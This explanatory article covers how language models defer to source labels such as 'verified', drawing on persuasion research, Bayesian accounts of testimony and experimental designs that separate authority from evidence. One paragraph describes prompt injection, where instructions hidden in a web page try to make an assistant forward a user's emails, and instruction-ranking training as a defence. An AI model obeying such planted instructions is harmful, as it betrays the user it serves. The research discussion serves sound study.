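# Deference to source authority in language models: who said it versus how good the evidence is

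## What does it mean for a language model to defer to a source?

A language model defers to a source when it accepts a claim because of who supposedly made it rather than because of the evidence given for it. People do the same when they take a doctor's word for something or trust an encyclopedia. Much of the text that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process comes with a marker of authority, such as a newspaper's name, a journal citation or the word "verified". Researchers have begun to measure how much these markers change a model's answers, and whether they change them more than the evidence warrants.

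*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) gives an example of the problem. An assistant built on a language model correctly states a museum's closing time, then runs a web search. The search returns a page with a different time and a claim that someone has verified it, and the assistant revises its answer. The search tool worked properly, but searching introduced an error when it should have guarded against one.

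They invented the museum, but their test records contain real cases like it. Qwen3.5-27B answered green when asked for the third colour of the Hungarian flag, after red and white. It answered blue when the same question came with a note that "according to the verified source" the answer was blue. The note did not identify the source or how it had been verified.

### What a model has learned and what it is reading

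A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers fit billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to an enormous body of text, then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. The parameters store what the model learned about the world during training. Many web pages describe the Hungarian flag, for example, so a model can usually name the colours when given only the question.

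The rest has to come from the input, also called the prompt or context, which is the text (and sometimes images) the model is given before it answers. Reading the input does not change the parameters. If the museum changed its hours after training ended, the model can get the new hours only from its input.

A model's memory is also unreliable. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) note in *Whose Facts Win?* that models often fabricate facts when they have to rely on what they learned in training, which is why developers now commonly supply them with outside documents. But these documents can be outdated or false, or can concern a different person with the same name. The result is a knowledge conflict, in which the input contradicts what the model learned or two parts of the input contradict each other.

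Outside material enters a model's input in several ways. In retrieval, software searches the web or a private database before the model answers and places the passages it finds next to the question. With tools, the model requests a search, a calculation or a database lookup, and the software adds the result to the input as text. Users paste in contracts, lab reports and news articles. They also paraphrase sources, for example by writing that a pharmacist told them two drugs are safe together. The company that runs the service can also put statements in a system message, a block of text that sets up the conversation and that users normally do not see.

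By the time the model answers, the messages and documents it was given are all text in one long sequence. Formatting marks where some of them begin. A source label is the words or image that indicate where a piece of content comes from, and the model receives it as just more input. Some labels can be trusted more than others. Retrieval software may take an outlet's name from the web address, which a stranger cannot easily fake, but anyone who writes a page can type "verified" in its body.

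A model's deference also depends on where the claim appears in its input. Kumar and Chopra placed a false endorsement either beside the question, in a block formatted like a retrieved document, or in a system message. Qwen3.5-27B gave the wrong answer 85% of the time when the endorsement was beside the question, 41% when it was in the document block, and 27% when it was in the system message. Three other models were also most compliant when the endorsement was beside the question, but they differed on which of the other two positions had more effect. The tests didn't use live search, so they measure how models respond to a bad claim already in their input, not how often real searches put one there.

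Deferring to a source is different from obeying it. Security researchers worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping a model will follow them. Developers respond by training models to rank instructions, so that those in a stranger's web page don't override the user's. Kumar and Chopra point out that this training teaches a model whose instructions to follow, but not whose factual claims to believe. An assistant could ignore a line on the museum page telling it to forward the user's emails and still repeat the page's wrong closing time.

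### Authority, evidence and track record

*Source authority* is the standing a source appears to have from its name, title, institution, place of publication or a label. Among the sources Schuster and colleagues invented for their tests, a civil registry has more authority than the social media account @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers borrow a distinction from research on human credibility judgements between presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about what government agencies or newspapers are like, and reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report about a particular source.

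A *surface cue* is a feature that signals authority without adding support for the claim at hand, such as the museum's logo on somebody else's travel blog or a citation to a real article about something else. In one example from Kumar and Chopra's records, Qwen correctly placed the French kings Louis IV and Louis V in the tenth century. It was then tested with notes that favored the eleventh century without giving a reason. Qwen kept its answer when a note said that one source suggested the eleventh, and when a note said that the eleventh was "strongly suggested". It switched only when the note credited "the verified source".

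*Evidence quality* is how strongly the content offered for a claim supports it, whoever offers it. A dated photograph of the sign on the museum door is better evidence than a bare sentence about closing times, even if the photograph is on an anonymous blog. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) varies this quality while keeping the source the same. Its scenarios describe photographs, logs, documents and audio records that bear on a disputed fact. The stronger version of a record shows the complete identifier of the item in dispute, while the weaker version omits part of it, so the reader can see the reported value but can't be certain it belongs to that item. The paper also distinguishes quality from independence. Five websites that copied the same mistaken listing count as one observation.

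A source's *track record* is how often its earlier reports proved correct, which Zhang and colleagues measure against later, trusted verification. Track record and authority both concern the source rather than the content, but a track record is real evidence. If a listings site got 48 of its last 50 closing times right, a reader has good reason to expect the next one to be right.

*Source deference* is accepting a claim because of the source it comes with. It is not necessarily a mistake. If the museum's own website contradicts what the model remembers, the model should normally change its answer, and Kumar and Chopra say that the aim is not to make models ignore outside information. Deference becomes *misplaced* when it goes beyond what the source's reliability and the visible evidence justify. Where that line falls depends on when it is reasonable to trust a source, which philosophers have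 debated for centuries.

The definition concerns what a model does with a source. A model may describe a source's reliability accurately and still give it no weight. Zhang and colleagues ask models which of two sources has the better history, and separately ask them to choose between the sources' conflicting claims. Some models almost always name the better source, yet make nearly the same choices after the histories are swapped.

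### How this differs from sycophancy

Much of the research on models that yield too easily concerns *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user wrongly insists that the Hungarian flag is red, white and blue, and the model apologises and agrees. This closely resembles source deference because in both cases the model starts with a right answer and gives it up in response to an unsupported assertion.

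A sycophantic model yields to the user, who already holds the false belief and may be glad to have it confirmed. A model that defers to a source yields to a third party. In the museum case, the user has no view about closing times and only wants to arrive before the doors shut, but ends up with a false belief they did not have before. Training a model to disagree with its users therefore won't necessarily teach it to doubt a web page. Kumar and Chopra's evidence suggests that the mechanisms behind the two habits overlap but are not the same.

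In real conversations, deferring to a source can be hard to tell apart from agreeing with the user. The user who quotes a pharmacist is passing on a third party's claim and perhaps also hoping for agreement, so a model that goes along could be deferring to the pharmacist or trying to agree with the user. The experiments don't fully separate the two. Kumar and Chopra compare the verified-source note with a user who says "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure" about the same wrong answer. That user also claims authority, so the comparison is between an outside authority and a self-declared one, with some differences in wording and position.

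### What research on people contributes

Psychologists distinguished a message from its source long before chatbots existed, and researchers on language models have adopted many of their distinctions. Adopting them doesn't show that models think as people do, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly don't assume this. They use the human research only to decide what to measure separately.

In the classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles on four current controversies and changed only the author or publication named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.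 The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

Across the four topics, the net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's position was 23.0% under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. The students learned the facts about equally well, scoring 84% and 82% on a quiz, but they were more willing to accept the conclusion when the source was trusted. They also judged the reasoning more favourably. Among those who had not agreed beforehand, 50% thought the facts justified the conclusion when the source was trusted, against 37% when it was not. The effect was large for submarines, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Hovland and Weiss had no neutral condition, so they could not tell whether trusted names had made the articles more persuasive or distrusted names had made them less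 so.

Four weeks later the gap had nearly closed, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. This pattern is known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people no longer spontaneously associated the content with its source. The analogy with models is weak here, since a claim and its source label stay together as long as both remain in the input.

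Every student read the same facts, so the experiment could not show how the effect of a source's name compares with the effect of better or worse evidence. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied both the source and the quality of the evidence. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination. The strong version relied on statistics and data, for instance that such exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as the writer's friend who had taken one and now held a prestigious post. Half the students were told that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, and half that it came from a high-school class. Some also believed that the exam might start the next year,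 when they would have to sit it, and others that it would start in ten years.

| When the exam would start | Arguments | Carnegie Commission | High-school class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

The figures are standardized attitude scores, and higher scores mean a more favourable view of the exam. Students who might have to take the exam responded to the quality of the arguments and hardly at all to the source. The source mattered more to students with nothing at stake. Among them, weak arguments from the Commission scored higher than strong ones from the high-school class, although the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Petty and colleagues put eight arguments in both versions because the number of arguments can itself be a surface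 cue. An earlier experiment had compared two arguments with six, and a listener can be impressed by six arguments without following any of them.

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, built such results into a general theory. People who take the central route weigh the merits of what they read, while people who take the peripheral route rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise. How much thought people give a message varies along a continuum and depends on their motivation and ability. Someone who cares a great deal about a tax reform but cannot follow the details may have to rely on the credibility of whoever proposed it. The theory raises a good question about language models, which is whether an answer changes with the arguments or with the source named. Its explanation applies less well to models, since they have no obvious counterpart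 to a personal stake.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people could not safely rely on one another's word as heavily as they do without some means of guarding against being misinformed. Vigilance in their sense is compatible with trust but not with blind trust. One form of it is directed at the source, with the listener judging whether the speaker is competent and means well. This judgment can vary with the topic and the occasion. Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints, for example, except when she is selling one. Another form is directed at the content, with the listener checking whether the claim fits with what they already believe. Content can sometimes be judged regardless of its source, since a valid proof is convincing even from a known liar and a contradiction is still a contradiction when a distinguished author writes it.

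Sperber and colleagues describe three situations in which a new claim clashes with an old belief. If the source seems unreliable, the listener can dismiss the claim. If the source is authoritative and the old belief was loosely held, the listener can correct the belief, as when a man you took to be in his early twenties tells you he is 29. If the listener is confident of both the source and the old belief, the listener has to revise something, and it is not immediately clear what. The museum assistant would be in the first situation if "verified" were only a word on a stranger's page, and in the second if the page belonged to the museum and the remembered time were several years old. To respond well, the assistant has to work out which situation it is in, and the word "verified" helps very little with that.

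## When is it reasonable to trust a source instead of checking its evidence?

Nobody has time to check everything they read, so a careful reader has to decide how much a source's word should count. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For a report from a source, it takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

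P stands for probability. The prior odds express how likely the claim seemed before the report, and the posterior odds how likely it should seem afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use to measure how informative the report is. If the source would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change the odds. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines sitting in a parked car with eyes closed while someone nearby describes the traffic. The descriptions seem worth believing until the listener looks and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

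The same reasoning applies to source labels. The word "verified" supports a claim only if it appears more often with true claims than with false ones. Similarly, a newspaper's name supports a claim only if the paper is more likely to print the claim when it is true than when it is false.

The prior odds matter as much as the source's reliability. Suppose a model's training leaves it 999 to 1 confident that the third colour of the Hungarian flag is green. If a source with a likelihood ratio of 4 says blue, the odds on green fall only to about 250 to 1. Blue would become the better answer only if the source were wrong less than once in a thousand times. Museum closing times change more often than flags do, so a model should be much less confident in a closing time it remembers, and a moderately reliable source could reasonably change its answer.

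### A worked example

Suppose the museum closes at either five or six, and a reader has no idea which. One listings site gives the time as five, and 7 of its last 8 reports were right. Another gives it as six, and 4 of its last 8 were right. Assume the sites make their mistakes independently, and each is equally likely to be right whether the museum closes at five or six.

If the records are exact, the first site has a 7/8 chance of listing five when the museum closes at five and a 1/8 chance when it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 7. The second site would list six half the time in either case, so its ratio is 1 and the reader can ignore it. The odds are 7 to 1 that the museum closes at five.

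Eight reports are a small sample, though, and a mediocre site could get seven right by luck. A standard correction adds one success and one failure to each record. The records become 8 out of 10 and 5 out of 10, which lowers the odds on five to 4 to 1.

| How the reader treats the records | Site saying five | Site saying six | Odds on five | Probability of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As exact rates | 7/8 | 4/8 | 7 to 1 | 87.5% |
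| With one success and one failure added | 8/10 | 5/10 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The same, with the records exchanged | 5/10 | 8/10 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The correction assumes that every accuracy between 0 and 100% seemed equally likely at the start. On that assumption, the average estimate after seven successes and one failure is exactly 80%. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which this average is the only feature of the reader's uncertainty that affects belief in the claim. A different starting assumption would give different odds. The formal models don't settle which assumption a reader should start from, and Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the two models they compare explains how trust in an unknown source begins.

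A reader who has to choose should still pick five every time. Always following the better site would be right 80% of the time, while picking five in 80% of such cases and six in the other 20% would be right only 68% of the time. If the sites' records are swapped, the reader should switch to six. Zhang and colleagues tested language models on this same swap of 7-in-8 and 4-in-8 records.

So a modest difference in reliability can justify a complete change of answer. The reader can reasonably choose five consistently, though it would be a mistake to say that five was certain.

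### When the reader can see the evidence

Sometimes the reader doesn't have to rely on the source at all. Suppose a curator says that the museum closes at six, and her only reason is the sign on the door. A visitor standing in front of the sign, who can read it as well as she can, learns nothing more from the fact that a curator said so. The slogan for this is that argument screens off authority. In probability theory, one fact screens off another if knowing the first makes the second uninformative:

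P(claim, given the evidence and the authority) = P(claim, given the evidence)

The curator's word was still useful before the visitor read the sign, because the curator's belief indicated that there was some evidence behind it. But a visitor who has heard from the curator can still learn something by reading the sign, since the curator may have misread it.

The equation holds only if the source's authority bears on the claim solely through evidence that the reader can fully assess. Usually the reader sees only part of that evidence. After years in the building, the curator is more likely than a passer-by to know whether the sign is out of date. A good authority is useful partly because they know about counterevidence that an outsider wouldn't think to look for.

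Readers can also misjudge the evidence they see. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes the philosopher Thomas Grundmann, who says experts have two independent advantages over novices, their evidence and their skill in reasoning about it. Giving a novice the same evidence removes only the first advantage.

How much weight to give an author's standing depends on how well the reader can check the work. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of experts' arguments in some field contain a hidden flaw, against 30% of amateurs' arguments, and that a reader catches half of all flaws. If the reader finds nothing wrong, the expert's argument has about a 97% chance of being sound and the amateur's about 82%, so the author's standing still matters a good deal. For a reader who catches 99% of flaws, both chances would be above 99%, and the author's standing would hardly matter.

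Finally, evidence can be fake. This matters especially for a language model, which usually reads a description of evidence rather than the evidence itself. A web page may report that fifty experiments found a drug safe, but its author could have invented them.

Hahn and colleagues show that such doubts limit how far a report can move a belief. A simple model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, also described by Merdes and colleagues, shows why. In the model, a reliable source always tells the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random. If a source has a 60% chance of being reliable, it will assert a true claim with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 4, however strong the evidence the source describes. A reader who began with even odds can't go beyond 80% confidence without checking the evidence or finding another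 source.

The effects of source and evidence therefore multiply rather than add. Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by having 97 sixth-form students in Wales judge short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. He read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Their ratings rose with better evidence and with a better source, and the evidence made more difference when the source was good. The Bayesian account predicts this pattern, but the experiment didn't test whether the students gave either factor the right weight.

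A source's claims are also evidence of how reliable it is. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked people about claims such as a nurse's statement that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They found that unexpected claims lowered people's trust in the speaker. Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts the same effect. In the model, if a source with a 60% chance of being reliable asserts something that seemed 10% likely, the reader's belief in the claim should rise to 31% and their trust in the source should drop to 23%. A reader can therefore reasonably find an unlikely claim somewhat more believable after hearing it, while trusting its source less.

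### Ten copies of one report

A search may return ten pages that agree. If each came from a separate investigation with a likelihood ratio of 4, a reader's odds should rise from even to more than a million to 1. If nine of the pages copied the first, the odds should rise only to 4 to 1.

Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule. Once the reader has taken the first report into account, a second report that agrees with it multiplies the odds by:

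P(second agrees, if the first reports the claim and it is true) / P(second agrees, if the first reports the claim and it is false)

A blind follower agrees with the leader whether the leader is right or wrong, so the probability of agreement is 1 in both cases and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who repeats 40% of a guru's true statements and 40% of the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

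In practice, copying pages often filter out a few false reports. Suppose each of the nine copying pages repeats every true report but independently drops one false report in twenty. If all nine repeat a report, the odds that it is true rise from 4 to 1 to about 6 to 1, so the ten pages count for slightly more than one. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the second source had a real chance of disagreeing, for example because it ran its own experiment or looked hard for objections to the first source's reasoning.

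In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and argues that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can be informative in at least one way. If nine doctors adopt a colleague's diagnosis because they have seen how often she is right, their confidence is evidence of her reliability, even though none of them has examined the patient. This is a reason to trust her more, but it doesn't justify counting ten diagnoses. Someone who already knew her record would learn little from the other nine.

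### The case for deference

Hardwig (1985) makes perhaps the strongest case for relying on others. *Epistemic Dependence* starts from the many things he believes without having the evidence himself, from the link between smoking and lung cancer to the state of his carburettor. He could investigate any one of them, but not all of them. Even with unlimited time, he could not follow the evidence for some, such as relativity, because he lacks the mathematical ability.

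He also argues that experts depend on one another in the same way. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how often a beam of light produces a certain type of particle. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The researchers then split into five groups to analyse the results, measuring 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Nobody could have done the work alone, and the result would have been obsolete long before one person finished.

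Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A patient who reads up on an illness and then overrules the doctors usually replaces a better judgement with a worse one. A layperson can raise an objection, but has to let the experts decide whether it is valid. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) notes a similar tension, since someone who cares about the truth should take the best available route to it, which is typically not their own reasoning.

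Hardwig adds that the layperson's reason for believing an expert is not evidence for the claim itself, because learning that someone has a case for the claim doesn't make that case stronger. The Bayesian account can explain this without two kinds of reason. The expert's opinion is evidence for someone who can't see the grounds for it, but it adds nothing for someone who can fully assess those grounds.

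Philosophers disagree about whether trust needs support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that perception, memory and ordinary inference can justify relying on what others say. Anti-reductionists hold that testimony is a source of justification in its own right. Goldman points out that this dispute doesn't help a reader whose sources contradict each other. Even if both sources deserve belief by default, the reader can't believe both and has to look for differences between them.

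### The case against deference

The obvious difficulty is knowing whom to defer to. Hardwig concedes that a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks, and that checking one expert by asking another merely extends the dependence. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives
- the number of other experts who agree
- credentials and other experts' assessments
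- signs of bias or self-interest
- track records

Most of these signs of reliability are easy to misread. A novice who doesn't understand the arguments may judge an expert by how quickly and smoothly they answer objections, which a well-coached witness can imitate. Experts may also agree because they copied one another or because their whole field shares a bias.

Self-interest is often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap gives readers a reason to look harder at a company's favourable report, though it doesn't prove that companies distorted the results, since they might have chosen to study more promising drugs. Hardwig also accepts bias and bad faith as good reasons not to defer. He thinks they matter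 more to laypeople than to experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. But a reader often has no record to consult. A juror can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

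A more radical objection is that expertise is worth less than people suppose. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. In a reply to a critic, Mizrahi maintains that an expert's judgement does not make a claim much more probable, which in Bayesian terms means that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. That may be true in some fields, but shared biases alone don't establish it, because an expert can be as biased as a novice and still know more. The ratio has to be estimated from data on how often experts in the field are right.

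Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, propose a Bayesian model of appeals to experts that includes both the expert's knowledge and the expert's trustworthiness. Under this model, an expert who knows a great deal but has a reason to mislead may deserve little weight. In two experiments, people's ratings of appeals to experts broadly matched the model's predictions.

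Deference that is reasonable for each member of a community can still harm the community. Willard (1990) argues in *Authority* that deferring to authorities is presumptively rational but tends to close off debate, and doubts that asking everyone to master complex fields is a solution. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* gives the AIDS activists of ACT UP as an example of outsiders who successfully challenged credentialed experts on technical questions. It adds that such challenges probably take a lot of organisation and work, and cover only a narrow area. A reader who dismissed every claim from people without credentials would have missed what these activists had to say, though their success doesn't show that the average outsider is right.

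These objections are good reasons to ask what a particular source's authority is based on, but they don't justify ignoring sources. A reader who can't check the evidence and disregards the source can rely only on prior beliefs.

### A test for misplaced deference

A researcher can test a model for misplaced deference by changing only the source label and seeing whether the answer changes. A change alone is weak evidence of misplaced deference, because when the evidence is equal, even a slight difference in reliability is a good reason to choose the more reliable source every time. If the two sources have very different track records, the model may be wrong to give the same answer for both.

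A change towards the claim that the label supports counts as misplaced deference if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The label is no more likely to accompany a true claim than a false one, as with an unexplained "verified".
2. The label does indicate some reliability, but too little to outweigh what the model already had good reason to believe and the other evidence in its input.
3. The model could assess all the relevant evidence for itself, and that evidence favours a different answer.
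4. The model changes its answer because several sources agree, but they all repeat one report that would not have justified the change by itself.

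## How can an experiment separate a source's authority from its evidence?

Outside experiments, sources with more authority also tend to offer better evidence. A museum's own website has more authority than a stranger's blog, and it is also more likely to carry a dated notice about opening hours. If a model gives the hours listed on the website, its answer alone doesn't show whether the site's authority or the dated notice affected its choice. Researchers therefore write or edit the input themselves so they can change one and hold the other constant.

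An experiment can separate a source's authority from its evidence in five main ways. The examples all use the same invented claim, that the museum closes at six, and their numbers are invented too.

### Endorsing a wrong answer

Suppose the museum really closes at five, and the model gives that answer when asked. In a fresh conversation the researcher asks again, adding "According to the verified source, the museum closes at six." If the model now answers six, it has flipped. Over many questions:

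flip rate = questions first answered correctly, then with the endorsed wrong answer / questions first answered correctly

The flip rate counts only questions the model first answered correctly, so it can differ from the raw rate. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right on its own, and gives the endorsed wrong answer to 44 of the 100 once the notes are added, the raw rate is 44%. But if the model had already missed 12 of those 44 questions without the notes, the flip rate is 32 out of 80, or 40%. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) report both rates in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*. They leave out unreadable replies and refusals, and state separately how common these were.

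The researcher can also vary who endorses the answer. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) uses endorsers at four levels of expertise. Kumar and Chopra include a version in which the source endorses the right answer. A good test also measures how often a correct source leads the model to correct a wrong answer, because a model that ignored every source would have a perfect flip rate of zero but be useless for looking anything up.

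### Changing only the label

The researcher writes a short article saying that a museum closes at six, then shows it to the model under a respected newspaper's name and again under a tabloid's, changing nothing else. The label effect is the difference between the two acceptance rates. Alternatively, the researcher can show the model both versions side by side and make it pick one.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with news outlets, academic venues and online shops. It also checks whether a model treats the different identities of one source alike, since a model might recognise a newspaper by name but not by its other online identities. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) swaps the masthead on a picture of a news page. Its controls include a page with no masthead and a page with a made-up one, because any masthead might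 make a page look more like news.

An unlabelled version also shows whether the newspaper's name helped or the tabloid's name hurt, which Hovland and Weiss could not tell from their experiment.

### Conflicting claims about things that don't exist

A model's training data may include facts about a real museum, but not about one that a researcher has just made up. If one document lists the invented museum's closing time as five and another lists it as six, the model can only base its answer on the documents.

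Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 such conflicts by altering one detail at a time in descriptions of fictional people, buildings, products and so on. They put the details in tables, so that a better-written document couldn't win on style. They also checked that models shown no sources picked the altered details about as often as the originals. Their measure compares the model's answer with and without labels:

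source preference = P(answer, with labels) − P(answer, without labels)

P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, which researchers can read directly from many models. Suppose the model gives "five" a probability of 60% when neither document has a label, perhaps because "five" comes first. The researcher then attributes "five" to a civil registry and "six" to a social media account, and the probability of "five" rises to 78%. The source preference for the registry is the difference, 18 percentage points. Subtracting the unlabelled figure removes any lean toward "five" that the model already had.

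A larger rise in probability doesn't always change the answer a user would see. Raising the probability of "five" from 60% to 78% leaves it the likelier answer, while a smaller rise from 45% to 55% changes the answer. If the probability is already 95% without a label, adding one can't raise it much.

Zhang and colleagues skip the unlabelled version and exchange the two sources' track records instead:

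swap effect = P(six, when its source has the better record) − P(six, when its source has the worse record)

A model that always follows the better record scores 100 points, and one that takes no notice of the records scores zero.

### Varying authority and evidence independently

None of these designs can say whether authority counts for more than evidence, because they don't vary the evidence. A factorial design varies both and tests every combination. In the museum example, the claim comes either from the city's tourist office or from an anonymous forum post. It comes either with a description of a dated photograph of the sign on the door or with nothing but the bare statement. Suppose that the model accepts the claim this often:

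| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High authority | 90% | 75% |
| Low authority | 55% | 40% |

Each effect is a difference between averages:

authority effect = (90 + 75)/2 − (55 + 40)/2 = 82.5 − 47.5 = 35 points

evidence effect = (90 + 55)/2 − (75 + 40)/2 = 72.5 − 57.5 = 15 points

override ratio = |authority effect| / |evidence effect| = 35/15 ≈ 2.3

The bars mean the ratio ignores the sign of each effect. In this experiment, authority affected the model a little over twice as much as evidence did. The tourist office's bare statement (75%) did better than the forum post with the photograph (55%).

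Liao and Cao call their version of this ratio the Source-Override Index. They calculate it from a regression on the log-odds of the model's answer, the logarithm of the odds used in Bayes' rule. The choice of scale matters because strong evidence adds 15 percentage points whoever makes the claim, but multiplies the tourist office's odds by 3 and the forum's by only about 1.8. The override ratio calculated from log-odds is about 2.1. A researcher asking whether evidence counts for more when it comes from a good source, as Hahn and colleagues did with their students, could get "no" in percentage points and "yes" in odds from the same four numbers.

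A bigger problem with comparing ratios is that each effect depends on how far apart the researcher set the two levels of that factor. Another team might test the same model but use a local newspaper instead of the forum as its low-authority source. A third team might keep the forum but use a page that contradicts itself about the hours as its weak evidence.

| Experiment | High, strong | High, weak | Low, strong | Low, weak | Authority effect | Evidence effect | Ratio |
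|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist office and forum | 90% | 75% | 55% | 40% | 35 | 15 | 2.3 |
| Tourist office and local newspaper | 90% | 75% | 80% | 65% | 10 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Weak evidence contradicts itself | 90% | 45% | 55% | 10% | 35 | 45 | 0.8 |

All three teams test the same model, yet one would report that authority overrides evidence and the other two would report that it doesn't. Standardising the factors, as Liao and Cao do, can't fix this, because it gives the levels of every two-level factor the same spacing, however different they really are. So ratios from different studies can't be compared directly. Ratios for several models can be compared fairly if the models are tested on the same materials, but researchers should still report both effects beside the ratio, because effects of 5 points and 1 point give a ratio of 5 even though neither would matter much in practice.

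A study's evidence factor can also turn out to be a surface cue. Liao and Cao's well-sourced and poorly sourced articles report identical facts and differ only in signs of sourcing, such as whether attributions are named or anonymous. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tests the effect of surface cues directly by adding statistics that look rigorous but are impossible, such as a margin of error far too small for the number of people surveyed. If these persuade a model as well as sound statistics do, the model is responding to the look of evidence.

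Their models give numerical estimates, so they measure how far an estimate moves towards one dissenting source:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenter's figure − average of the other sources)

If the other sources put the museum's annual attendance at 80,000 on average, the dissenter says 50,000, and the model answers 56,000, then the dissenter's influence is 24,000/30,000, or 0.8.

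Another factorial study, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026), crosses true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, and compares both kinds of citation with none. This design can show what adding a citation does, but not how a model weighs a citation against evidence, because the model sees only an author, a venue and a year. For the general-knowledge claims, even the "real" citations are to papers in other fields.

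### Hiding and restoring labels on real search results

The experiments so far all use material that researchers wrote. In a real search, pages differ in length, detail, accuracy and in other ways. Suppose a model searches the web for the museum's closing time and must choose which of ten pages to rely on. If it usually chooses a well-known travel site, that may be because the site's pages are better.

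A researcher can save the list of results a model chose from and have it choose again, first with every web address and site name removed, then with them restored. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) restores them in stages, first the web addresses and then the names in the text. The pages are otherwise the same each time, so a change in the choices comes from the restored labels.

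Hiding the labels is never perfect. A site's house style or its usual layout may still give it away, in which case the experiment underestimates how much the source matters. Song and colleagues therefore also take pairs of results that meet the same requirements and exchange their labels:

label effect = share of choices going to items under the preferred label − share going to items under the dispreferred label

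They look, too, for cases in which the label wins over the better item. When two results differ by one requirement, and the model picks only the one that meets fewer, they call it an inversion:

inversion rate = choices of the worse item alone / cases in which the model chose exactly one of the two

Models make mistakes for many reasons, so the inversion rate means little by itself. An effect of source authority would appear as a higher rate when the worse item comes from the preferred source than when the better item does.

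### What else could change the answer

Position is an obvious possible confound, because many models favour the first or last option regardless of what it says. Schuster and colleagues run every conflict in both orders. Song and colleagues rotate each list of results until every item has appeared once in every position, so a list of ten takes ten runs. A report's position in the text can also be confounded with its date, since the latest news often comes last. Zhang and colleagues vary the two separately, so that the more recent event sometimes comes first.

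Adding any note to a prompt might change a model's answer. Ravikiran and Vohra control for this with a filler sentence saying that the question came from an evaluation set. The control is only partial because the filler, unlike the endorsement, doesn't mention the wrong answer. A better comparison keeps the wrong answer but attributes it to a less authoritative source, as Kumar and Chopra's notes about the French kings did. The wording also has to match across sources. In Ravikiran and Vohra's prompts, an expert "chose" the wrong option but a student "guessed" it, and a guess deserves less weight whoever makes it.

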